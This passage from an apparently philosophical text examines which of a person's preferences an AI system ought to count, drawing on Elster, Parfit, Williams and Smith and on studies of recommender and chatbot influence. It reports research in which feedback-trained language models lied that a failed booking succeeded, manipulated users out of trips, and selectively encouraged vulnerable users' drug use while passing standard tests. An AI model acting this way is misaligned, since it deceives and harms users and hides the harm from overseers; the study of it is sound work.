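Elster's condition protects some of the preferences Barnes has in mind. A deaf person who could have a cochlear implant and declines it is free to choose either way, so necessity did not shape that choice. When no treatment exists, the person doesn't meet the condition, but that doesn't prove the preference is adaptive. A designer might instead discount only preferences that adapted to an injustice, such as a university's refusal to admit women. This matches many people's intuitions, but the system would need a theory of justice as well as a history of the person's desires.

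### Evolution and the genetic fallacy

Any theory that discredits desires because their causes have nothing to do with reason must also account for desires that evolution produced. Brandt's account starts with pleasures that evolution selected because they helped creatures survive. Evolution also partly explains why parents love their children. If an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit a desire, very few desires will be left.

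*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines a related argument that our values are unjustified because they were shaped by natural selection, which does not track which values are correct. Local versions of the argument apply to particular values, such as favouring our own species or wanting wrongdoers to suffer, while global versions apply to all of morality.

A common objection is that such arguments commit the genetic fallacy of judging something by its origin instead of its merits. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream, and he was right about the ring. Dale and Saad illustrate the reply with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. This doesn't show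 that the belief is false, and one species does grow wild there, but you no longer have any justification for the belief until you find some evidence. Kekulé's idea is different because chemists later tested it.

The reply works well for beliefs, but it is less clear that it applies to desires. The pill is a problem because it would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true. If Hume is right that desires don't represent anything, a liking for tripe can't be true or false. *The Desire Machine* argues, against Hume, that desires represent their objects as good. In that case, a desire could be undermined in the same way if the process that formed it would have produced it whether or not its object was good. But we would need an independent idea of what is good to identify such processes. Elster avoids this by appealing to autonomy. The fox did not choose its new preference,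 but people did not choose the desires that evolution gave them either.

So the fact that a desire didn't come from reasoning can't be enough to discredit it. That fact may still justify looking at the desire more closely, especially if the desire depends on a belief or the person would be unhappy to learn where it came from.

According to Dale and Saad, if the most ambitious debunking argument succeeds, nobody can make even a reasonable guess about which values an AI should have. Telling the AI to follow whichever moral theory is correct wouldn't help, because the decision to give that instruction depends on values that the argument also undermines. They note that it may be more reasonable to reject an argument that would overturn so many beliefs.

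More limited arguments could remove some values or change their weights, and might lead designers to exclude preferences that come from prejudice against outsiders. But a system might take these arguments too far. Dale and Saad imagine an AI that learns to reject bias in favour of humans because it comes from tribal instincts. It might then also reject the belief that friends and family are especially important, which may have similar origins. Hiding the arguments probably won't work, since a capable AI could rediscover them or guess why someone had removed them.

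They recommend that AI systems err on the side of changing their values too little, and that people remain able to correct them. Responding badly to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, even though responding properly won't make a dangerous one safe. They propose a parliament of AIs with deliberately different moral and empirical views, which can act only when most or all of them agree. To test it, they suggest giving the members fabricated evidence that the belief that early death is bad comes purely from evolution. The members then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is imaginary. If the rules require unanimity, one vote against blocks the proposal. This approach relies on inaction being fairly safe, so it would work badly for an AI driving a car on a motorway.

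The same caution makes sense for one person's preferences. A system that wrongly discounts a suspect desire may act against something the person cares about because of a doubtful theory about her past, whereas if it wrongly accepts the desire, she can usually still question it later.

### What Dana's history changes

Brandt's test, like any exposure test, rejects both Dana's desire for the glass (a) and her taste for tripe (b), but Hubin's objection is a good reason not to reject her taste for tripe. Elster would object to that taste only if she had acquired it solely because she couldn't get anything else.

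Nobody has said how Dana came to be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays (c), and a theory that looks only at origins can't judge her indifference without knowing that. If she has always been this way, it's hard to say what went wrong when the indifference formed. Evolution explains most people's concern about future pain better than it explains Dana's indifference, so a debunking argument could more easily target their concern.

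Dana's faith, (f), may have come from her parents or teachers, which is one of Brandt's seven defects. But many atheists also learned their views at home, so a system that discounted her faith for this reason would have to discount their unbelief too. Brandt would ask whether her desire to stay survives reflection on how she acquired it, and some believers have already reflected at length on how they acquired theirs.

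The genetic approach is most useful for (d), Dana's loss of interest in studying. She stopped wanting to study after the university barred her, as Elster's theory would lead us to expect. If she didn't deliberately change what she wanted, her present lack of interest has less authority. This doesn't mean that her old desire automatically returns, or that the system should enrol her. The system could look for a university that would admit her, tell her about it and find out whether she wants to go. If she turns it down when she is free to accept, the system has much better evidence that she no longer wants to study.

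Elster's account fits Dana's three hours of videos (e) less well, because nobody took away her other options. But the recommender strengthened her desire to watch without her noticing, so a genetic theory gives that desire less authority than her neighbour's love of films. The desire might still pass Brandt's test, because the recommender could have made it so strong that Dana would want to watch even after learning exactly how she had been influenced.

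## Preferences changed by the system that learns them

The recommender behind Dana's video feed learns from what she watches. When she watches for an extra half-hour, it treats this as evidence that she wants more of the same. But if its earlier recommendations created that want, the recommender helped produce the evidence it is learning from.

A system rewarded for satisfying preferences can raise its score by giving people more of what they want, or by getting them to want what is easy to supply. The score is the same either way. Keyun Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that AI systems may become very good at satisfying wants they helped to create, so that people's choices are no longer independent evidence of their welfare. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering"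 for a gradual version, in which long interaction turns the system's objectives into the user's own wants. (This is nearly the opposite of the laundering that discards suspect preferences.)

### Putting preferences inside the model

Reinforcement learning usually assumes a fixed reward function. The system acts, the world changes, and the function scores the result. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. They add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates events. If s is the state of the world and a is the system's action, the probability of what comes next is

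T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The system's action can therefore change the person as well as the world. The reward R_θ depends on θ, so the same person may score the same event differently at different times. If no single policy is best under R_θ for every θ she could reach, somebody has to decide which of her evaluations count.

Dana's feed can serve as a two-step example. On each of two evenings, the recommender either leaves her to choose her own videos or pushes gripping clips at her. At first, she values an evening left alone at 1 and a pushed evening at −2. A pushed evening gets her hooked, and she then values a pushed evening at 6 and an evening left alone at 0. An evening left alone returns her to her original state. The total for each plan depends on which Dana does the scoring:

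| Plan | Dana as she is each evening | Dana at the start | Dana at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone, leave alone | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Leave alone, push | −1 | −1 | 6 |
| Push, leave alone | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Push, push | 4 | −4 | 12 |

Scoring each evening by Dana's preferences at the time favours pushing on both evenings. Pushing on the first lowers the score by 2, but it changes her preferences so that she gives the second evening 6. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time implicitly have this objective. Scoring both evenings by her final preferences rewards influence even more, and would favour pushing even if there were only one evening. Carroll and colleagues think that training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers resembles this second objective.

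Her initial preferences favour leaving her alone, which looks like the right answer. But if she is already hooked when the system starts, two pushed evenings score 12 and two evenings left alone score 0, so the system keeps her hooked. If she broke the habit on her own, the system would try to restore it. The outcome depends on when the system first records her preferences, and Dana's feed has already raised her viewing to three hours a day.

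Serving initial preferences can also change a person for the worse. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

If the system considered only the present evening, it would leave the original Dana alone, since 1 is more than −2. But it would push her if her first pushed evening were pleasant and worth 2. Clickbait works like this, and one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons was to avoid it. Longer horizons create the opposite problem, because the system then counts the later rewards of slow influence. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases with two possible preference states and an irreversible change between them. In these cases, a system that plans far enough ahead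 will cause the change if the average long-run reward afterward is higher than it could be otherwise.

Other objectives use what would have happened without the system as a baseline. One scores events by the preferences the person would have had without it. This lets her change naturally, but the system can't help her to develop beyond that. A stricter version forbids the system to alter the course of her preferences at all, which would rule out most tutoring. Carroll and colleagues themselves propose accepting a policy only if every reachable version of the person thinks it at least as good as the system doing nothing. In the example, the original Dana ranks every plan with a push below being left alone, so the system can only do nothing. They concede that this will often happen.

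The remaining option is to choose one version of the person and always use her evaluations. The mathematics doesn't determine which version to choose, but informed and deliberative theories can be read as ways of choosing one.

### Simulated users

Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender much like Dana's. Each day it picked one of 1,000 videos for a user. Five features of each video related to the user's preferences, and five related to irrational susceptibilities, such as a weakness for cliffhangers. The more closely a video matched the user on both sets of features, the more likely the user was to finish it, but only the match with preferences gave the user any value.

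In this model, a recommender that knew everything about the user and maximised completed videos got users to finish about 77 per cent of them, compared with about 46 per cent for one that always chose the video the user would most enjoy. But the average value to the user was about −2.4 with the first and about +3 with the second, where 0 is the value of doing something else. The users' preferences stayed fixed, so the loss came entirely from exploiting their weaknesses.

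In *SimUSER* (2025), language models played 50 users of a film site that recommended only action and horror, and the simulated users' preferences changed. When asked to rate 500 random films, they tended to rate those genres higher the further they had scrolled, especially after 20 pages, and generally rated very different genres lower. The experiment was meant to reproduce a known human tendency to like what is familiar, so it is better evidence about the simulator than about people.

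Users may also resist a recommender's influence, but only if they notice it. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, show mathematically that users who know about the influence can prevent or limit shifts in their opinions by consuming less of what the system recommends, while still getting some benefit from the platform.

Language models can learn to influence people without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained small, safety-trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Admitting the failure earned bad ratings, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers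 used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the lying stopped. The model instead learned to make the failed booking matter less by talking users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful temptations, such as drug use. The 2 per cent who would reward encouragement had background descriptions hinting that they were gullible or dependent. The model learned to encourage those users while giving the others proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. The users were simulated, and the researchers call some settings unrealistic, but the study shows that good average behaviour can hide manipulation of a few people.

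### Experiments with people

Controlled experiments have since measured how conversations with AI change what real people want. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation.

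At first, participants rated the warmer, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, so ratings from first conversations, which developers often use in training, would overstate how much people keep liking a warm model. Yet the warmer versions left people more attached than the colder ones did, and raised their intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.83 points. About 23 per cent of all participants came to like the AI less but want it more, as measured by their sadness when conversations ended. The warmer versions brought no measurable benefit to emotional or social health.

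In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After a five-minute conversation, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human. The effect appeared whichever partner people had originally wanted.

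In a longer trial with OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal matters rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent (people could choose both). Among those assigned to personal topics, the share choosing AI rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent, but it hardly changed among those assigned to non-personal topics. These are stated preferences, and nobody checked whom participants later turned to.

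This change isn't obviously bad. After talking to an AI, people found it more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected, so some may simply have learned what the option was like, as in Sobel's ice cream tasting. Kirk and colleagues' result is more worrying, because someone who is only discovering that they like something shouldn't come to want it more while enjoying it less. A system can also gain if the alternatives become less attractive. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports such an effect from flattering chatbots.

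Conversations can change values too. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), chatbots made people's moral judgements stricter or more lenient, and the shifts were still present after 14 days. People may not notice such influence. Participants in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) discussed a decision with either a neutral or a manipulative agent, and rated the two kinds similarly.

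Developers can't rely on user approval to detect the problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated method to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that might distort users' beliefs, or lead users to hand over their value judgements or act against their values. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more thumbs-up than average. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that the AI had written, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

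### Constructive Alignment

If a system is going to change people's preferences anyway, designers could try to govern the changes. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose this. Their model tracks the world, the person's preferences and her beliefs, and distinguishes the AI's actions from the design of the interaction, such as how it frames options. The system pursues its best estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

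- Inner coherence limits conflict between her immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- Reflective endorsement requires that she doesn't reject the course of events when she looks back from the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the system moves her preferences from where they would otherwise have been.
- Epistemic integrity forbids the system to make her factual errors worse, on average.
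- Empowerment under uncertainty tells the system to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

For reflective endorsement, let τ be the whole course of events and θ_T her preferences at the end. D measures how much she would then prefer some readily available alternative, and ε is the amount of dissatisfaction allowed:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

In the two-evening example, pushing on both evenings passes easily, because Dana is hooked by the end and wouldn't change anything. If the recommender pushes on the first evening and leaves her alone on the second, she recovers and wishes it had left her alone on both. This plan fails unless ε is at least 3, the difference between an evening worth 1 and one worth −2. The constraint can therefore accept lasting influence while rejecting influence that wears off.

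Bounded influence is meant to prevent this. It compares Dana's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy, and adds up the gap over time. Suppose she would want one hour of videos a day without the recommender, and wants three with it. The gap is two hours a day, so the total reaches a limit of 100 hours after 50 days.

But a music teacher who gave her a lasting wish to practise for two extra hours a day would use up the allowance just as quickly. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline for education may be a human tutor, and they accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences involve addiction or discrimination. The choice of baseline then largely determines which influence is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a starting point and leave the measures, limits and baselines to be settled.

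### Whether later approval can clear the system

Parents and teachers also shape the people who later judge them, but this does not always make later approval worthless, since a former pupil can be right to thank a teacher. Approval seems to count for something when the person could easily have come to the opposite view, as many former pupils do.

Suppose we initially think a change was equally likely to be good or bad for Dana. If she would approve of a good change 90 per cent of the time and a bad one 30 per cent of the time, her approval raises the probability that it was good from 50 to 75 per cent. Now suppose the recommender's influence makes her approve of good changes 95 per cent of the time and bad ones 90 per cent of the time. Her approval is still sincere, but it raises the probability only to about 51 per cent.

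If a person's final approval defined what was good for her, instead of being evidence of it, the AI that was best at manipulating her into approving would count as serving her best. Asking her whether the AI's methods were fair may not solve this problem. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) considers an AI that changes its users' views about what counts as manipulation, so that they come to see covert influence as legitimate persuasion.

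So people's later approval of a change doesn't by itself show that the system served them. Regret is stronger evidence that it didn't, because people who regret a change reject it despite the influence that produced it.

### What a genetic filter would need

A genetic filter first needs a record of what influenced a person's preferences. For Dana, this would include which videos the recommender showed her, how it presented them, what it was rewarded for, and what she watched and enjoyed before and after. The company running the feed probably has much of this, but an independent assistant may not. Privacy also limits what anyone can check. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, so they mostly measured the potential for harm.

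Besides the record of what happened, the filter needs an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Randomised experiments can provide this for groups. In Shi and colleagues' short experiments, the difference between 70.1 and 45.5 per cent implies that at least a third of the people who chose AI after talking to one would have chosen a human if they had talked to a human instead. The difference doesn't identify those people. It also doesn't show what anyone would have wanted after no conversation, because talking to a human had effects of its own.

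Even a perfect counterfactual would show only that the system had changed a preference, not that it had done anything wrong. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story about the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. If the pushed evenings were piano lessons, which Dana disliked at first and then came to love, every total in the table would stay the same, but most people would be pleased for her.

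*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* mentions three possible marks of manipulation: bypassing someone's reason, influencing them covertly and trying to get them to make mistakes. A good piano teacher does none of these. Dana can hear what she is learning to appreciate, and she knows the teacher is trying to change her. But openness isn't enough. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* cites an experiment in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after they were warned about the bias.

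What Dana ends up wanting may also explain part of the difference. If an app used the recommender's tricks to get her to practise the piano for three hours a day, many people would mind less than they do about the videos. A genetic filter can't take what she ends up wanting into account, so it would have to treat the two apps alike.

### The verdict on Dana's video feed

Suppose Dana watches three hours a day, up from one hour before the recommender began to influence her. Similar people who were randomly assigned to a feed without personal recommendations now watch an hour and a half. A reasonable estimate is that the recommender accounts for about half of Dana's viewing. A system trying to serve her shouldn't treat that half as independent evidence of what she wants, and neither should the recommender when it learns from her viewing.

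Some of the increase may deserve full authority. If the feed introduced her to documentaries that she enjoys and can say why, she has learned something about her own tastes. If she opens the app more often while enjoying it less, the rest of the increase looks more like the pattern in Kirk and colleagues' study. Asking her tonight whether she is happy with three hours won't settle the question, because the recommender may have produced her answer too. The system could offer her a month with an unpersonalised feed and see what she goes back to, much as one might restore a lost option on Elster's account. Until then, her desire for the extra viewing has reduced authority. Her old habit of one hour doesn't automatically become authoritative instead, since she might have changed without the recommender.

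## Deliberative theories, which ask what ideal deliberation would leave

If neither Dana's three hours of videos nor her old habit of one hour settles how much she should watch, we might consider what she would want after thinking it over properly. On deliberative theories, a desire has authority because the person would have it after such thinking. A desire that rests on no mistake and has an ordinary history can still lack authority if good thinking would change it.

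In *The Best Objection to the Self-Interest Theory*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes what he calls the Deliberative Theory. According to this theory, a person has most reason to do whatever would best achieve what she would want at the time of acting if she had deliberated ideally. Her deliberation is ideal if she knows the relevant facts, thinks clearly and is "free from distorting influences". A fact is relevant if knowing it would change her desires. Parfit is describing reasons for action, but a filter can use the same idea by treating the desires that remain after ideal deliberation as authoritative.

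### Inputs, steps and a stopping point

To run this as a procedure, a designer would have to decide what goes into the deliberation, which steps are allowed and when it stops. Parfit's formulation specifies the person's present desires and the relevant facts as inputs, but it gives little detail about the steps and no rule for when to stop.

John Rawls is more specific in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he identifies a person's good with the plan of life she would choose after careful reflection. Knowing the relevant facts, she considers what it would be like to carry out each plan and picks the one that would best realise her more fundamental desires. She also uses simple rules of comparison, such as preferring a plan that achieves everything another plan does and more. Rawls adds that she should stop deliberating when further improvements to her plan are no longer worth the time and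 effort.

Rawls's stopping rule is sensible for people, but it could have strange results when a machine applies it. Suppose another hour of thought would improve Dana's plan by an amount worth 1 to her, while an hour of her time is worth 2. Under the rule, she should stop. But if a computer can simulate the same hour using almost no time or resources, it should continue, perhaps for the equivalent of centuries. By then the simulated Dana may have little in common with the real one.

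The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons* (1981), starts from everything that already motivates a person, including her desires, loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and habits of evaluation. He imagines someone who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix tonic with petrol that he mistakes for gin. Williams says this person has no reason to drink the mixture, despite believing otherwise. Facts that a person doesn't know can also give her a reason to do something, but Williams thinks they must bear fairly directly on what she is doing. He therefore doesn't count every fact that might change her mind.

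Williams later summed up his view as the claim that a person has a reason to do something only if there is a sound deliberative route to it from her existing motives. He gives no rule for when deliberation should stop, and he hardly needs one, since he asks only whether such a route exists.

Michael Smith adopts most of this account in *The Moral Problem* (1994). *Converging on values* (Hubin 1999) summarises his view as the claim that a person's reasons depend on what a fully rational agent would want the actual person to do, which makes it similar to Railton's ideal advisor theory. *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999) lists the requirements for full rationality: the agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. Smith adds that she is free of depression, apathy and similar conditions, and that she wants her desires as a whole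 to be coherent and justified. In effect, deliberation ends when nothing remains to correct or justify, and a real person may never reach that point.

### What deliberation adds to the facts

Suppose Dana wants both to visit her mother and to go to a concert on Friday evening. She knows every relevant fact but still has to work out that she can do both if she sees her mother at six. Williams counts this kind of ordering as a step in deliberation. Another is deciding what would satisfy a vague want, as when someone who wants entertainment works out what would make an entertaining evening.

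If Dana can't do both, she must decide which matters more to her. Williams warns that if one option matters more, that doesn't mean it supplies more of some common commodity. A system that has already stored a number for each of her wants treats this decision as made, although Dana may not have made it yet.

Deliberation can also change what a person wants for its own sake. Williams describes someone who favours some development because he has never properly imagined it. Once he imagines more concretely what it would involve, he may stop wanting it, and imagination can create new desires in the same way. The exposure reading of informed desire also relies on imagination, but Williams allows other people's persuasion to assist it, whereas Brandt tried to admit only facts and logic into his procedure.

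Smith thinks people change their basic desires mostly by looking for a systematic justification of them. Suppose a man wants to help a neighbour who has lost her job, a colleague with a sick child and a family whose house has burned down. He notices that a general concern for people in trouble would make sense of all three wants, and he comes to have that concern, which then counts against his indifference to the homeless man outside his office. He has learned no new facts, so belief correction could not have produced this change.

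This step is powerful, but more than one generalisation can fit the desires he began with. A concern for people he knows might also explain the same three wants (if he knows the family), but it wouldn't apply to the homeless man.

### Agony that survives reflection

A deliberative theory that restricts only how a person thinks will approve whatever she still wants after deliberating. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit imagines a smoker who doesn't care about her further future and still wouldn't after informed deliberation. On a deliberative theory, she has no reason to stop smoking. If she gets lung cancer, she will desperately want to live, but the theory counts only what she wants now or would now want after deliberating. It would also approve someone's choice of agony tomorrow to avoid mild pain today, if that person would still make the choice after informed deliberation.

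Parfit adds that such a preference looks worse if it comes from reflection. Having it wouldn't show that the person was irrational if a surgeon had implanted it, but it would if he had reached it by calmly considering the facts. So a test that approves the preference because it survives calm reflection seems to count evidence of irrationality in the preference's favor.

One reply is to accept the verdict but doubt that such cases occur. Williams agrees that a person who has no interest in what he needs, even after deliberating, has no reason to pursue it, at least in the sense Williams thinks defensible. But he stresses that we could seldom know this about anyone. When we insist that a man has a reason to take his medicine, although he says he doesn't care about his health, we may be assuming that at some level he must want to be well. This is useful advice for an AI system, because a model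 that predicts a smoker is completely indifferent to her own death is probably wrong. But the reply doesn't help if she really is indifferent.

A defender could instead rely on Smith's requirement of coherence. A person who avoids mild pain today evidently minds pain, and indifference to tomorrow's agony fits badly with that. Parfit doubts that consistency can rule out such indifference. Two desires can be rational even if they can't both be satisfied. A parent who can rescue only one of two children may reasonably still want to save both. He thinks desires are inconsistent in an objectionable way only if they rest on beliefs that can't all be true, such as the belief that the same feature of an experience makes it both good and bad in the same way. Someone who doesn't care about tomorrow needn't have any such belief.

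Parfit also replies to the argument that circular preferences let others take a person's money. He says this is an objection to the effects of such preferences, and that the effects might be good. For example, someone who enjoyed every exchange could go round the circle indefinitely.

Smith requires desires to be justified as well as free of contradiction. A defender can say that nothing justifies caring about today's pain and ignoring tomorrow's. But Hubin would reply that nothing justifies the ordinary concern for both days either, so the defender still has to settle the dispute about intrinsic irrationality.

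The deliberative theorist's remaining option is to stipulate that nobody thinking clearly could be indifferent to being in agony tomorrow. But the theorist would then be deciding in advance which desires are irrational, as with the owner of the Doomsday Machine, so in these cases the deliberative theory has become an intrinsic one.

A designer might reasonably combine deliberation with a short list of limits that rules out pointless agony. It would be better to state these limits openly than to hide them in the definition of clear thinking, so that people can dispute them.

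### When the order decides the result

Even without such cases, the same person may reach different conclusions through deliberation. Suppose Maya has some money to give away and finds two principles attractive. Impartiality requires giving everyone's needs equal weight, while loyalty requires putting her relatives first. Her initial support for each principle is +2, and she adopts any principle with a score above zero. If she adopts impartiality first, favouring relatives starts to look like prejudice, and her support for loyalty drops to −3. If she adopts loyalty first, her support for impartiality drops to −3, because treating her brother like a stranger now looks cold.

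If Maya considers impartiality first, she adopts it, rejects loyalty and gives to strangers. If she considers loyalty first, she gives to her relatives. In both cases she starts with the same values and facts, follows the same rule and makes no mistake. Thinking for longer won't change either result, because she would reject the same principle again if she reconsidered it. Real deliberation involves many more considerations, and just ten can be considered in more than 3.6 million orders.

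The difficulty is greater because the facts that count as relevant can depend on whether Maya has already adopted impartiality or loyalty. Figures on poverty abroad may change what the impartial Maya wants but not what the loyal Maya wants.

Maya could reduce this dependence on order by examining both principles before adopting either, and then choosing the one with more support. If impartiality began at +3 and loyalty at +2, she would choose impartiality whichever she examined first. This procedure doesn't help if the scores are equal or if she can't compare the two principles, and she may later think of another principle that would have changed the comparison.

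Maya could also try every order and keep only the conclusions they share, much as coherent extrapolated volition relies on agreement between different people. But no principle survives in both orders, so she would be left with the values she started with, and she still couldn't use them to decide where to send the money.

Williams can accept all this. He says that having a reason to do something doesn't mean having most reason to do it, so Maya may have reasons on both sides. But if Maya asks an assistant to donate the money for her, the assistant needs to know what she has most reason to do.

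### Choosing which ideal self to trust

Philosophers have recently discussed a broader version of this difficulty, called rational underdetermination. A person's values, together with all the facts, may support several very different lives equally well. The problem can also arise for theories based on desires, even though desires seem to have strengths that we can compare. These theories also count desires that a person would acquire with better information, which adds many more options.

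An example from this debate is Greenie, a woman who wants the usual things, such as health and friendship, and cares intensely about the environment. Ideal deliberation might turn her into a marine biologist, a climate scientist, an investment banker who funds green technology, or an eco-terrorist who finds the work meaningful and loves her comrades. The terrorist would despise the biologist's comfortable life and the biologist would be appalled by the violence, although both developed from the same values.

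To choose the idealised version closest to the actual Greenie, a designer would have to decide whether closeness depends on how many of her present values a version keeps, how strong those values are or how long she has held them. It also isn't obvious why closeness should matter, since the reason for idealising was that her present outlook may be confused. The versions could instead vote, as in the parliament of Danas, and a suitable voting rule might well produce a winner. But the actual Greenie might be unable to work out the result, and she might not care about it if she could, since the versions in the majority could have incompatible reasons for their votes.

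A recent proposal, the trusteeship solution, gives the choice back to the actual person. Greenie should do what one of her ideal selves would want her to do, namely the one she would choose to be if she knew about all of them. The chosen self then acts like a trustee, using her own judgement about Greenie's interests rather than simply following Greenie's instructions.

It seems right that the actual Greenie should make the decision, even though she is the ignorant and muddled person whose judgement needed improving. Idealisation has already limited her choice to candidates who are fully informed and coherent, so none would be a rational mistake.

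This is a good reply, but the solution works only if Greenie would make a definite choice. If she would pick whichever of the biologist and the banker she heard about first, the order of presentation again decides the result. She might also choose the terrorist, and nothing in the theory would count against that choice. The proposal seems more promising as practical advice for an AI system than as a definition of what Greenie ought to do. The system could describe where further reflection might lead and let her decide, although its descriptions might influence her.

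### Whether rational people would converge

If all fully rational people ended up with the same desires wherever they started, the order of their deliberation wouldn't matter. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith argues that nobody has any normative reasons unless fully rational people's desires would converge in this way, and that we have some grounds for expecting that they would.

Smith doesn't expect everyone to like the same drinks. He prefers beer to wine, but he treats such preferences as part of a person's circumstances. He can therefore agree with a wine drinker that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to go to a bar that serves good wine.

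Sobel admires this treatment of tastes but uses the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals to point out how much agreement Smith still needs. Gibbard's dislike of spinach is a taste, because he is willing to eat spinach if he ever comes to like it. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he opposes it even in an imagined case where he wants to be cruel. Smith's convergence requires all rational people to agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then to share the same ideals, personal as well as moral. Yet some people want to keep dressing fashionably even if they stop caring about fashion, without thinking that everyone else must do the same.

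Smith thinks convergence is necessary because otherwise a person's reasons would depend on the desires she happened to start with, which are arbitrary. Sobel replies that his liking for chocolate ice cream gives him a reason to choose it over vanilla, even if other rational people would choose differently. Taken literally, Smith's claim also implies that without convergence nobody has a reason to avoid pain, which is hard to believe.

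Smith bases his optimism mostly on history. He says moral argument tends to produce agreement and has helped end disputes that once seemed as entrenched as today's. Sobel answers that many of the arguments that produced agreement contained errors, addressed people in no position to object, or persuaded for reasons unrelated to their merits. In other cases, he says, arguments worked because the people involved already shared a culture and a moral vocabulary. To support his prediction, Smith would need historical cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and good reasoning.

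Religion makes this especially difficult. Smith largely agrees with Parfit's suggestion that belief in God has held back moral reasoning, and that ethics without religion is still too young for anyone to predict whether people will agree. But Sobel notes that much past moral agreement relied on religious authority. If religion distorted moral reasoning, the agreement it helped produce is poor evidence of what ideal reasoning would achieve.

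Sobel's criticism seems right. It shows that designers have no good argument for assuming that rational people would converge, though it leaves open whether they would. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) now says that his earlier book gave the wrong account of how reason can criticise basic desires, and he looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

### The verdict on Dana's wants

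Deliberation rules out (a), drinking from the glass, just as it rules out Williams's petrol and tonic.

Whether Dana keeps her taste for tripe, (b), depends on which effects of imagination the theory counts. If it counts any change caused by a vivid picture, she loses the taste. But nothing in the picture bears on her other concerns, so her disgust may be one of the distorting influences that Parfit's formulation excludes. If so, she keeps the taste, which seems the better result.

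Her indifference to future Tuesdays, (c), passes a purely procedural test if it survives clear thinking. Deliberation might still change her plans. She can foresee that on Tuesday morning she will pay to undo whatever she arranges on Monday, so she may decide to leave her dental appointments alone and save the money. But her attitude to the pain would stay the same, and only a rule about the content of desires would discount it.

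For (d), her loss of interest in studying, Williams's approach starts from what motivates her now. If she is still curious about the subject, or still wants a career that needs a degree, deliberation may lead her back to studying. If those motives have gone too, deliberation would leave her loss of interest in place, however unfair its cause. Parfit's formulation could avoid this by treating the university's refusal as a distorting influence, but it would then need a genetic theory of which influences distort.

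Weighing matters most for (e), the videos. Three hours a day is 21 hours a week, and Dana may never have compared that total with sleep, friends or other uses of the time. If she did, she would probably still want to watch some videos, but for fewer hours. However, the recommender may have weakened her interest in the alternatives, and then even careful weighing would start from values the recommender had altered.

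Her faith, (f), is the hardest case. Whether God exists is presumably a relevant fact, so an ideally informed Dana would know the answer. No designer can supply it, and any deliberation a system could actually carry out would have to rely on arguments and experiences that thoughtful people interpret differently. If Dana first accepts that long practice of prayer can teach people things outsiders can't check, the demand for evidence anyone can check will seem too narrow to her. The testimony of believers will seem weak if she accepts that demand first. Like Maya, she could reach either result without making a mistake, and Smith's hope of convergence gives her no good reason to think that further reflection would lead to the same result from both starting points.

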